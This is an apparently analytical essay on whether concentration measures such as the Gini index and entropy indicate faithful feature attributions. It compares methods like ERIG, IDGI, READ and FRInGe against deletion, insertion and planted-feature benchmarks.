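A Gini penalty would favour the second and third models equally over the first. The second has stopped using x₂, but the third still depends on it, because setting x₂ to zero reduces its output to zero. Integrated Gradients misses this dependence because the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) only passes through points where the two features are equal, and the slope with respect to x₂ is zero there. Expected gradients would miss it too, since every baseline in the data lies on the same line.

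The input (1, 0) never occurs in the data, so it is reasonable to ignore the third model's behaviour there as long as the two features never differ. But someone who takes the zero to mean that they can stop collecting x₂, and records it as 0, will create that input.

Researchers therefore also need to measure the effect of removing features in both the old model and the new one. For each input, they remove each feature or patch separately and compute the Gini index of the resulting effects, Gₑ, alongside that of the attribution, Gₐ. If both rise together, the model has probably become sparser and the attribution reflects this. If Gₐ rises much more than Gₑ, much of the gain is in the attribution alone. For example, between the first and third models, when the effects are (2, 1), Gₐ rises from 0 to 0.5 but Gₑ only from 0 to 0.17.

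These two indices don't show whether the scores are on the right features. To check that, the researcher needs to divide the concentration index of the effects by Gₑ. An increase in this ratio, but not in Gₑ alone, would be evidence of a better ranking.

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that back each other up, so the test should also remove the low-scoring features together. The health survey would be convenient for this because it has only 35 variables, so single removals take 36 model runs per patient, including one for the intact record. The researcher could then keep only the ten variables with the highest average attribution, replace the other 25 with values from randomly chosen patients, and compute ROC-AUC again. If ROC-AUC stayed close to its original value, the network would be making its predictions from a short list of variables. A large fall would mean that the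 network still depended on variables with low attribution.

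## Measurements across explanation methods

Comparing explanation methods on one fixed model avoids the ambiguity that retraining introduces, because removing a given feature has the same measured effect whichever method scored it. If concentrated attributions tend to be more faithful, the methods with the highest Gini index should also do best on deletion and insertion tests.

Noise is the main reason to expect more concentrated maps to be more faithful. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports that small irregularities in a network's gradients can give small scores to pixels all over an image, including many that provide almost no evidence for the prediction. A method that suppressed this noise would leave more of the attribution mass on the relevant pixels, making its maps both more concentrated and more faithful. This resembles the case of an even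 haze, where faithfulness always rises with the Gini index. The paper compares its noise-suppressing method, ERIG, with five others on six image networks, and its published figures can be used to check whether concentration and faithfulness rise together.

### Six ways of dividing the credit

Five of the six methods belong to the Integrated Gradients (IG) family. They follow a path from a reference image to the actual image in 200 steps, record how much the output changes at each step, and divide that change among the pixels. IG divides it roughly in proportion to each pixel's gradient g. Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) uses g² instead. ERIG uses a softmax of g²:

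wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

The temperature τ controls how even the weights are, and the paper recommends a value of 3. For a model with three pixels, the weights at a single step would be:

| Gradients | IG | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.90, 0.10, 0) | (0.89, 0.06, 0.04) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (0.90, 0.10, 0) | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) |

IG and IDGI depend only on the ratios between gradients, so they divide the credit the same way when every gradient is ten times smaller. ERIG concentrates the credit when a gradient is large but divides it almost evenly when all gradients are small. It is designed to ignore gradient spikes on parts of the path where the output barely changes.

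The remaining two members of the family change the path. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, while Guided IG first changes the pixels that have small gradients, to avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. The sixth method, SmoothGrad, is not part of the family.

### Concentration against deletion and insertion

These results are for ResNet101, a convolutional network, with the methods ordered by Gini index. Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for insertion and for overlap with the object in the image.

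| Method | Gini | Normalised entropy | Deletion | Insertion | Object overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | 0.83 | 0.891 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.021 |
| Guided IG | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.045 |
| ERIG | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.162 |
| Blur IG | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.064 |
| IG | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.997 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.129 |

IDGI has the highest Gini index and the best deletion and insertion scores, and SmoothGrad has the lowest Gini index and the worst insertion score. Guided IG is an exception to this pattern, with the second-highest Gini index but the worst deletion score.

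The paper doesn't correlate concentration with these scores. The rank correlations below are this report's own calculations from the paper's averages for each method. A value of 1 would mean that the more concentrated a method's attributions are, the better it does on the test.

| Network | Gini and insertion | Gini and deletion | Gini and deletion, without Guided IG | Entropy and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
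| ResNet101 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| EfficientNet | 0.83 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Base | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| EVA-02 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| DeiT3 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Every correlation is positive, so the more concentrated methods tend to score better. The tendency is fairly strong for insertion and weak for deletion on most networks. But with only six methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the Gini correlations across all six methods does. The six networks also aren't independent trials, because the same methods are compared on each.

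Guided IG accounts for almost all of the weakness in the correlation between concentration and deletion score. It is among the three most concentrated methods on every network, yet it has the worst deletion score on five of them and the second worst on ViT-Base. Without it, the correlation is at least 0.9 on every network. Anyone choosing between Guided IG and ordinary IG by Gini index would pick Guided IG on all six networks and get a worse deletion score each time.

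The strong correlation among the other five methods is also less informative than it looks. IDGI and ERIG both weight pixels by squared gradients, and their deletion scores are within 0.03 of each other on every network, so they behave almost like one method. Squaring by itself makes the weights more concentrated. It also changes how the pixels are ranked, because gradients with opposite signs no longer cancel along the path. The better ranking and the higher concentration may therefore both come from squaring. If so, concentration would identify good methods only among those that share this design.

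These figures are averages over many images, so they don't show whether the more concentrated of two maps for the same image is usually the more faithful one. In the paper's plots, the methods' scores overlap substantially from image to image, which makes a ranking of averages a poor guide to any single explanation.

### Why the Gini index and entropy disagree

By the Gini index, IDGI is the most concentrated method on five of the six networks, but by entropy complexity, ERIG is the most concentrated on all six. The paper also uses three measures borrowed from image analysis. One is the entropy of the map's grey levels, which is low when most pixels have similar brightness. The other two are the file size of the map when saved as a JPEG and the amount of detail lost in compression (JPEG error). ERIG also ranks first on all six networks by grey-level entropy and JPEG error.

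According to the paper, IDGI has a high Gini index because it puts its mass on a few isolated, extremely large values, though its background is still noisy. ERIG has no such extreme values, but its background has little noise, which lowers its entropy. This describes the maps reasonably well, but it doesn't fit well with how the two measures work. When both measures use the same scores, a tall spike affects entropy more than it affects the Gini index, as in the earlier comparison of a spike with a ramp. A noisy background should also lower IDGI's Gini index.

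However, the paper computes the Gini index from a version of the map prepared for display, and the other four measures from an 8-bit greyscale version. The difference is large, as Guided IG's results on ResNet101 show. Its normalised entropy is 0.998. For a map of 224 × 224 pixels, the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of pixels, 10.82, so the entropy is only 0.002 × 10.82 = 0.022 below its maximum. By Pinsker's inequality, at most √(0.022/2), or about 10%, of the mass departs from an even spread. The Gini index of the same scores can be at most twice that share, about 0.21, but the paper reports 0.80, so the two figures must come from different scores.

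A likely cause is the treatment of negative scores. If a greyscale rendering shows the lowest score as black and the highest as white, a score of zero becomes mid-grey, and the empty background counts as mass. This would affect IDGI and ERIG less, because their weights are never negative, so most of their scores have the same sign. It would also explain why their entropies range from 0.82 to 0.94, while those of the other four methods are all at least 0.996.

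The entropy correlations in the table therefore deserve little weight, even though most are higher than those for the Gini index. The order of the other four methods depends on entropy differences of less than 0.002.

Preparing the map for display could also affect ERIG's Gini index. A softmax gives every pixel a positive weight, so even the lowest score in the raw map is above zero. Subtracting that minimum from every score would raise the Gini index, as it did for RISE in the linear example. To compare methods fairly, a researcher should compute both measures from the absolute values of the raw scores.

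### Concentrated maps and marked objects

IDGI has the lowest overlap with the marked object on all six networks, despite its high concentration and good deletion scores. The paper concludes that IDGI's attribution is concentrated on a small number of gradient irregularities, which carry over into the map when the gradients are squared.

However, the overlap score is only weak evidence that IDGI's pixels are in the wrong place, because a map with few high-valued pixels scores low even when all of them are inside the object. To compute the score, the researchers scale the map to run from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above a threshold, and divide the number of kept pixels inside the object by the number of pixels that are kept, inside the object, or both. They average the result over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. If an object covers 14,000 pixels and only 100 pixels exceed the threshold, all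 of them inside the object, the overlap is 100/14,000, or about 0.007, which is IDGI's score on ViT-Base.

The same effect probably contributes to the overall relationship between concentration and overlap. The rank correlation between the Gini index and object overlap, calculated from the published averages, is negative on all six networks, ranging from −0.37 to −0.66.

The paper's results on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird images, are more direct. Researchers can remove a beak or a wing and measure how the network responds. One score measures what share of the parts the network doesn't use are also left out of the explanation.

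| Network | IDGI | ERIG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B | 0.87 | 0.92 |

IDGI highlights more irrelevant parts than ERIG, which supports the paper's account, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in object overlap. The two methods rank the parts by measured effect almost equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16, but ERIG ranks them clearly better on ViT-B.

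Another of the paper's experiments separates localisation from faithfulness by giving ERIG's weights the sign of the gradient at each step. Background pixels tend to push the output up at some steps and down at others, so their signed contributions cancel, while contributions on the object are more consistent. On all six networks, overlap rose but the deletion score worsened. On ResNet101, overlap went from 0.162 to 0.251 and the deletion score from 0.33 to 0.70. The signed maps look more like the object, but they give low scores to pixels that demonstrably affect the network's output.

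### Concentration and noise

The paper treats concentration as a possible by-product of removing noise. To measure noise separately, it estimates the variance of unstructured fluctuations between neighbouring scores and reports the negative logarithm, so higher values mean a cleaner map. Shuffling the pixels changes this measure but not the Gini index.

Across the 36 combinations of method and network, the noise score has a rank correlation of 0.36 with the Gini index and 0.66 with entropy complexity. Leaving out ERIG, in case one method drives the result, lowers these to 0.27 and 0.43. Some orderings also conflict. For example, Guided IG has a higher Gini index than SmoothGrad on every network, but SmoothGrad has the cleaner maps. The noise score's correlation with max-sensitivity, a measure of stability, is much higher, at 0.91.

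Part of that agreement may arise because neither measure satisfies the Scaling criterion. Dividing every attribution score by 10 adds 2 to the noise score and makes max-sensitivity ten times smaller, without changing the explanation. A method with small raw scores therefore looks both cleaner and more stable. This matters for ERIG, whose noise score exceeds that of the next-best method by 6.7 to 10.5 points. On ResNet101, ERIG's max-sensitivity is more than 100 times lower than that of IDGI, the next best. Its lead over the next-best method shrinks to about twelvefold on relative input stability, which divides the change in the map by the map's own size.

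ERIG may well remove noise, since its advantage remains after the correction. But the published noise scores overstate how much it removes, so they can't establish that its concentration comes mainly from removing noise.

### A video model with a clear leader in concentration

Trędowicz and colleagues measured concentration and faithfulness on VideoMamba, a network that processes a video as a long sequence and summarises it in a running internal state. Their method, READ, works backwards from the final state to calculate how much each cell of the video contributed to it. They calculated faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, ranking cells from all frames together. The datasets were SSv2 (clips of people handling objects), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and COIN (instructional videos).

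| Method | Mass@1/2: SSv2 | Kinetics | COIN | Faithfulness: SSv2 | Kinetics | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.390 | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| MambaLRP | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.474 | 0.547 | 0.610 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.243 |
| Random scores | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.293 | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
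| Fixed centre map | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

On every dataset, READ puts half of its attribution mass on fewer than 3% of the cells, while MambaLRP spreads the same share over more than 6%. MambaLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, is nevertheless more faithful than READ on all three datasets. It is also more faithful on the smaller and larger versions of VideoMamba.

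The two most concentrated methods are still far more faithful than the other two, so concentration separates strong methods from weak ones here. But it does not show whether MambaLRP or READ is more faithful, the comparison where a researcher would most need a tie-breaker.

The result also depends on whether cells or whole frames are ranked. When the test removes whole frames, READ does better than MambaLRP on COIN (0.298 against 0.253) and slightly better on Kinetics-400 (0.144 against 0.139), but MambaLRP stays ahead on SSv2. Across 54 combinations of dataset, network size and type of test, a standard statistical test of average ranks finds no significant difference between the two methods.

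The centre map is a control that gives the highest scores to the middle of every frame, regardless of the video or the network. Trędowicz and colleagues also measured contiguity, the fraction of selected cells that touch another selected cell. The centre map has a contiguity of 1.00, compared with 0.86–0.90 for READ and 0.81–0.87 for MambaLRP. A map can therefore be compact and still contain no information about the model.

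The centre map is less concentrated than random scores. Raising its scores to a high power would make it more concentrated than the random scores, but would add no information.

It also does surprisingly well on localisation, because people tend to film objects in the centre. On SSv2, its highest score falls inside a marked box in 70% of frames, the same as for Integrated Gradients and more than Layer-CAM's 66%. The order of the two leading methods can also depend on the localisation test. MambaLRP's highest score falls inside a box more often than READ's (90% against 81%), but READ has more of its positive mass inside the boxes (86% against 81%).

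### Changing concentration within one method

Methods differ in many ways besides concentration, so a cleaner comparison changes the concentration of a single method and repeats the faithfulness test. All three papers contain something close to this.

ERIG's temperature, τ, directly controls how concentrated the scores are. Lowering it gives more of the credit at each step to the pixel with the largest gradient. In the limit, each step credits only one pixel, so with 200 steps at most 200 pixels can have a score. Raising the temperature makes the scores more even. In tests with τ from 0.001 to 1,000, faithfulness and object overlap both peaked at a τ of around 3. At low temperatures, the maps concentrated on a few strong and possibly noisy gradients and missed the wider evidence.

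A related experiment lowered the temperature along the path, so the weights were almost even near the black image and extremely concentrated near the actual one. The deletion score worsened by 0.20 to 0.35 on every network. Insertion improved from 0.49 to 0.54 on ResNet101 and slightly on EfficientNet, but fell on the other four. Reporting only insertion on ResNet101 would therefore make the more extreme weighting look helpful.

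Two processing steps make READ's maps sparse. The first keeps only the 96 most influential channels in each block of the network. The second reduces a cell's score when blocks contribute to it with opposite signs. It divides the absolute value of the summed contributions by the sum of their absolute values, then multiplies the score by the square of that ratio. If two blocks contribute 3 and 1 to a cell, the ratio is 4/4 and the score stays at 4. If they contribute 3 and −1, the ratio is 2/4, its square is 0.25, and the score falls from 2 to 0.5.

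Without these steps, the faithfulness scores change only a little:

| | SSv2, frames | SSv2, all cells | Kinetics, frames | Kinetics, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both steps | 0.154 | 0.390 | 0.144 | 0.452 |
| Without them | 0.174 | 0.393 | 0.128 | 0.443 |

The two steps reduce faithfulness on SSv2 and improve it on Kinetics-400. The outcome also depends on how the researchers remove cells. If they replace the cells with the average colour of the clip, a weaker penalty for disagreement generally improves faithfulness. If they delete the cells from the sequence, the weaker penalty still improves the ranking of frames but worsens the ranking of all cells together. Trędowicz and colleagues kept one setting throughout for consistency, and their results give no general reason to prefer the sparser maps.

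In *FRInGe*, the sparser maps are clearly worse. The method starts from the actual image and changes it step by step until the network considers every class equally likely, adding up gradients at each step. The full version discourages speckle with two smoothing terms, one for the image and one for each change to it. The paper compares it with a version that smooths only the image and with two versions without smoothing, one of which also ignores the geometry of the network's predictions. Each entry gives the result for ResNet-18, then ResNet-50.

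| Version | Gini | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing, with geometry | 0.785 / 0.791 | 0.347 / 0.403 | 0.207 / 0.261 |
| No smoothing, without geometry | 0.764 / 0.763 | 0.358 / 0.415 | 0.195 / 0.246 |
| Full version | 0.706 / 0.702 | 0.492 / 0.581 | 0.130 / 0.161 |
| Image smoothing only | 0.661 / 0.605 | 0.409 / 0.560 | 0.165 / 0.152 |

The most concentrated version has the worst insertion and deletion scores on both networks. The least concentrated version has the best deletion score on ResNet-50 but isn't the best overall. These results support the paper's decision to treat the Gini index as purely descriptive.

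Some of the advantage of smoothing may come from the comparison's deletion test, which replaces pixels with blurred ones. A speckled map removes isolated pixels first, and the network can fill these in more easily than the whole patches that a smooth map removes. The researchers also tuned the method for insertion, deletion and infidelity on some of the images they later used for testing.

### Comparing the concentration curve with the output

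Because ranking tests ignore the sizes of the scores, *FRInGe* also reports Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which Walker and colleagues introduced in 2024. As the insertion test restores pixels, MAS tracks two quantities: the share of the model's confidence that has returned, M, and the share of the attribution mass restored so far, D. Plotted against the fraction of pixels, D is the attribution concentration curve. At each point the score is

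M − |M − D|

with negative results set to zero, and MAS is the area under these scores. For a given ranking, it is highest when the concentration curve matches the insertion curve exactly.

In an additive model with effects (3, 3, 2, 1, 1), the insertion curve is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1. An exact attribution has a MAS of 0.62, equal to its ordinary insertion area. Squaring the scores leaves the insertion area unchanged but lowers MAS to 0.54. Making the original scores almost equal, without changing their order, lowers MAS to 0.50. MAS therefore penalises both too much and too little concentration, although a method can still raise its MAS by improving its ranking alone.

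Of the four versions of FRInGe in the table, the full version has the best insertion and deletion MAS on every network, and the most concentrated version has the worst. On ResNet-18, insertion MAS is 0.597 for the full version and 0.399 for the most concentrated. Compared with ten other methods, FRInGe has the highest average insertion MAS on five of six networks, but Blur IG does best on ordinary insertion and deletion. On ResNet-18, Blur IG has an insertion area of 0.563 against 0.492 for FRInGe, and an insertion MAS of 0.577 against 0.597. Which method looks more faithful depends on whether the test accounts for the sizes of the scores.

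The paper notes that Blur IG may also benefit from the test because both use blurring. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, saw a similar problem with class activation maps. Their method splits a network's prediction into a contribution from each feature and a remainder for interactions, and they also use it to produce such maps. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged map have almost the same score, so their exact order means little, and Caicedo and colleagues delete whole regions instead of single pixels. They report sparseness as a separate score and caution that no evaluation metric is neutral across families of methods.

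Tests that use the sizes of the scores can introduce their own bias. Suppose a researcher masks each word in a sentence at random, with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and measures the average drop in output. For an additive model with effects of (3, 3, 2, 1, 1), the exact attribution gives masking probabilities of (1, 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33) and an average drop of 80% of the output. An uninformative attribution that gives all five words the same score produces a larger drop, 100%, because it masks every word.

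To correct for the advantage of masking more words, the researcher repeats the test with the same scores randomly shuffled among the words. This keeps the concentration fixed and changes only which words have the high scores. Shuffled versions of the exact attribution cause an average drop of 67%, so the correct placement adds 13 percentage points. The uninformative attribution gains 0 because its scores are all equal and shuffling them changes nothing. The exact attribution therefore scores higher once the shuffled result is subtracted.

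## Tests with a known right answer

The comparisons so far used deletion, insertion and similar tests to judge which methods were faithful. No one knew the correct attribution for those networks, so the tests need checking too. Researchers can apply them to explanations that are worthless by construction, such as random scores. They can also plant the evidence in the data, so that they know what a good attribution should highlight.

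### The Gini index of noise

A map needs no connection to a model to have a high Gini index. For a large map of independent random scores, the index is the average gap between two scores, divided by twice the average score:

G = E|X − Y| / (2 × E[X])

The absolute values of independent standard Gaussian noise have a Gini coefficient G of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. G is the average gap between two absolute values divided by 2μ, where μ is the average absolute value. If a and b are independent standard Gaussian values, the gap between |a| and |b| is the smaller of |a − b| and |a + b|. Dividing a − b and a + b by √2 gives two independent standard Gaussian values, so the average gap is √2 × m, where m is the average of the smaller of |a| and |b|. Therefore G = m/(√2 × μ). The gap also equals |a| + |b| minus twice the smaller one, so the average gap is 2μ − 2m, and G = 1 − m/μ. Solving the two equations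 for G gives √2 − 1.

For squared noise, the gap is |a² − b²| = |a − b| × |a + b|. This is twice the product of two independent absolute Gaussian values, so it averages 2 × 2/π. The average of a² is 1, so G = 2/π, or about 0.64.

A map with one random pixel has the highest index possible. The table also gives Mass@1/2, calculated from the same distributions.

| Worthless map, 224 × 224 pixels | Gini | Mass@1/2 |
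|---|---|---|
| Uniform random scores | 0.33 | 0.293 |
| Gaussian noise, absolute values | 0.41 | 0.239 |
| Gaussian noise, squared | 0.64 | 0.124 |
| One random pixel | 1 − 1/50,176 = 0.99998 | 0.00002 |

*H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of interacting pixels, calls a Gini index of 1 "perfect sparsity". Suwal and colleagues associate higher sparsity with explanations that are easier to understand. But a program that marked one pixel at random in each image would score within 0.00002 of 1, so even the highest Gini index doesn't show that a map is informative.

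The noise values are more useful as a baseline. For a method that squares gradients, noise alone would produce a Gini index of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the video comparison, Integrated Gradients was only slightly more concentrated than squared noise, with half of its mass in 10.8–12.2% of the cells compared with 12.4%, but it was far more faithful than random scores. READ was much more concentrated than any of the three kinds of noise.

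The noise has to go through the same processing as the map. Suppose signed Gaussian noise is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for display. Among 50,176 values, the lowest is typically about 4.25 standard deviations below the mean, so shifting it to zero puts the mean 4.25 standard deviations above zero and gives a Gini index of 1/(4.25 × √π), or 0.13. Averaging the absolute scores of three colour channels instead gives an index of about 0.25. The same noise can therefore have an index anywhere from 0.13 to 0.64, depending on processing steps that papers often don't report.

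### Dummy explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, compared nine real explanation methods with three dummies that don't use the network. One dummy gives each pixel a uniform random score, another is a Sobel filter, which marks edges, and the third puts the same Gaussian bump in the centre of every image. The researchers applied 14 metrics to all twelve methods, using two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one network on 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images.

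Concentration metrics, including the Gini index and entropy, consistently ranked the central bump poorly. Stassin and colleagues expected this because the bump is broad. They didn't expect any particular rank for the other two dummies, since a Sobel map's concentration depends on the image.

The bump ranks poorly because it is wide, not because it ignores the network. A narrow bump with standard deviation s, in an image of width W, has a Gini index of about 1 − 4π(s/W)². If s is a tenth of W, the index is 0.87, which is higher than that of any of the six methods in the ResNet101 comparison.

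The faithfulness metrics should have ranked all three dummies at the bottom, but none did so consistently across the networks and datasets. On ResNet-50, pixel flipping (another name for the deletion test) and a patch-based version of it both gave the random map a good rank. A metric that checks whether the output keeps rising as more important pixels are added ranked the central bump best on one dataset and worst on the other. On VGG-16, all the methods had nearly the same average rank.

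The choice of replacement pixels also mattered. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random replacement. For pixel flipping, the method rankings from some pairs of replacements had a correlation below 0.2. Only the patch-based version was stable, with correlations above 0.85.

The concentration metrics did not correlate significantly with the faithfulness metrics. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with twelve methods and a correction for many pairs of metrics, only a very strong correlation could reach significance. The Gini index and entropy ranked the methods almost identically, with correlations from 0.94 to 1. This supports the suspicion that they disagreed in the ERIG paper because they were computed on differently processed maps.

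### Random scores on Vision Transformers

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found the same weakness in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They applied four common removal tests to ten explanation methods and a map of uniform random scores, on three networks and three datasets. The random map scored about as well as the real methods, and better than some advanced ones. Integrated Gradients did best on the three tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels first, but worst on the one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first.

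Wu and colleagues use a photograph of a linnet to show how even a random map can score well. After the top 30% of pixels were removed, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 for all three maps they compared, including the random one. Removing more pixels could hardly lower it further, so all three maps scored well. Wu and colleagues suspect that confidence fell because the altered images were too unlike anything in the training data.

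The arrangement of the removed pixels may contribute. Removing a random 10% of pixels takes about 26 of the 256 pixels in every 16 × 16 patch. Removing the same number in the order given by a smooth map can blank out about 20 of the 196 patches and leave the others intact. Random removal damages the whole image, so it may hurt the network more, even though a random map contains no information about the network.

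Gradient methods often produce maps that are both concentrated and speckled, and a deletion test may reward the speckle, which makes any correlation between the Gini index and a deletion score harder to interpret. Stassin and colleagues expect the sparser gradient maps to beat other kinds on faithfulness metrics most of the time, and advise comparing only methods that produce similar maps. Three of the six networks in the ERIG comparison were Vision Transformers, so its positive correlations are weaker evidence that concentration measures faithfulness than they first appear. The video comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because every real method in it did far better than random scores.

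Wu and colleagues propose a replacement test called SaCo. It ranks the pixels by attribution, divides them into ten equal groups and removes each group separately from the intact image. For every pair of groups, it takes the difference between their total attribution scores. The difference counts as positive if removing the higher-scoring group has at least as large an effect as removing the other, and negative otherwise. SaCo is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1.

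Random scores have an expected SaCo of 0 and were near 0 in the experiments. On ImageNet, the best method scored 0.46, Integrated Gradients scored 0.16, and one established method scored only 0.01. The values depend on the number of groups. The best method scores 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty, where it is barely ahead of the runner-up.

Sharpening an attribution map can also raise or lower its SaCo score without changing how it ranks the patches. Suppose five patches have scores of (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and only the last two are in the wrong order. SaCo is then 0.90, and squaring the scores raises it to 0.975 because the mistake now has less weight. If only the top two are in the wrong order, SaCo is again 0.90, but squaring lowers it to 0.825. If the ranking has no mistakes, SaCo is 1 however concentrated the scores are.

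### Testing the metrics themselves

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics without needing a correct explanation. Their framework, MetaQuantus, alters either the input or the network's weights, generates new explanations and recalculates the metric. It makes two kinds of change:

- A minor change leaves the predicted class the same. For example, it may add noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel. A good metric should give similar values and rank the explanation methods in the same order.
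- A disruptive change alters the predicted class, for example by multiplying every weight by heavy random noise. A good metric should give clearly different values that indicate worse explanations.

The overall score is the average of four results, two for each kind of change, and runs from 0 to 1. Each entry below gives the ImageNet result first, then the MNIST result.

| Metric | Overall score | Ranks unchanged after slight input noise | Worse value after scrambling the weights |
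|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.64 / 0.56 | 87% / 84% | 40% / 8% |
| Entropy complexity | 0.56 / 0.52 | 100% / 100% | 12% / 0% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.48 / 0.54 | 34% / 19% | 55% / 59% |
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 / 0.63 | 71% / 30% | 86% / 80% |

Faithfulness Correlation removes sets of pixels and correlates their summed scores with the fall in output.

Hedström and colleagues report that the concentration metrics had the lowest overall scores of the five families they tested, which they attribute to the simplicity of the calculations. The concentration metrics scored only slightly below the faithfulness metrics, and on ImageNet the Gini index scored higher than Faithfulness Correlation. As a sanity check, they also tested a fake metric that always returned the same values. It passed both tests for minor changes and failed both for disruptive ones, for an overall score of 0.50,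 which is only slightly below Entropy's.

The last two columns are more informative. Concentration metrics give very repeatable rankings but respond weakly when the network is ruined. On MNIST, scrambling the weights made the Gini index worse in only 8% of cases, and a statistical test found almost no sign of a difference in Gini values between the trained and scrambled networks' explanations.

Faithfulness Correlation responds to scrambled weights more often, but its rankings are hardly repeatable. Its ranks agreed 34% of the time on ImageNet, where the test compared three explanation methods, and 19% on MNIST, where it compared six. Random ranks would agree 33% and 17% of the time. Part of the instability may arise because the metric randomly selects which pixels to remove and what to replace them with. Pixel flipping is clearly better than chance on both datasets, though far from stable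 on MNIST.

A study that correlates the Gini index with Faithfulness Correlation image by image would therefore probably find little correlation, even if concentrated explanations were more faithful. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may not be valid. Entropy, for example, gives repeatable rankings, but that doesn't make it a valid measure of faithfulness.

### Planting the important features

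Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built one of the early datasets with planted features. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, in every combination, to make 100,000 images. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, using the same images for both. The object should matter far more to the first network than to the second.

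They confirmed this by removing the objects and the scenes in turn. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene network's accuracy fell to 10% and the object network lost no accuracy.

A good attribution should therefore give the object a higher score in the object network than in the scene network. Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, showed the largest difference among the methods that score pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which tends to trace edges, highlighted the dog almost equally whether or not the network relied on it. In another test, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch optimised to leave the network's output nearly unchanged. Most of the methods gave the patched region a much higher score than before in over 80% of the images. Only Grad-CAM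 and the plain gradient largely avoided this error.

Yang and Kim report no measure of concentration, so these results are only indirect evidence. The results do show a sharp outline around an object that the network ignores, which a reader could easily mistake for a precise explanation.

Their comparison between networks may also favour diffuse maps. The comparison rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and averages the scores inside the object. Suppose the object covers 20% of the image. A map that fills the object evenly has an average of 1, but a map that spreads its mass equally over 2% of the image, all inside the object, has an average of only 0.1. The concentrated map can show a difference of at most 0.1 between the two networks, even if it perfectly reflects what each network uses.

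Other planted designs favour concentration. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains networks on artificial tables with 20 columns, of which only five or six determine the class. The correct attribution therefore has a Gini index of at least 0.75 with five columns and at least 0.70 with six. Almost any procedure that removes small scores will move a noisy attribution closer to the correct one. A benchmark in which all 20 columns mattered equally would favour evenly spread attributions.

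The way a benchmark scores recovery can add to the bias. A common choice is the share of attribution mass on the planted features. Here is how four attributions would do if five of 20 features had equal effects:

| Attribution | Gini | Mass on planted features | Misplaced mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the mass is an even haze | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| All on one planted feature | 0.95 | 1 | 0.80 |
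| All on one random feature, on average | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The third attribution omits four of the five important features but has a perfect recovery score. The hazy attribution misplaces less than half as much mass as the third but scores much lower. A fair test has to count missed features as well as false ones.

### When the model ignores the plant

Planting a feature makes it useful for the task, but the network may not use it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes correct answers based on the process that generated the data from those based on the trained model's behaviour. Only the second kind is relevant to faithfulness. The framework uses artificial data because researchers can remove features from it without creating unnatural inputs.

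In *AGOP-IxG*, the reference attribution comes from the formula that generated the labels, which can easily differ from what the network learned. The network classified 92.1% of the test cases correctly on the linear dataset and 85.1% on a nonlinear one. These accuracies don't show whether it learned the formula, because the labels contain random noise and even a perfect model would make some errors. If the network also used a few irrelevant columns, a faithful attribution would include them and score lower as a result.

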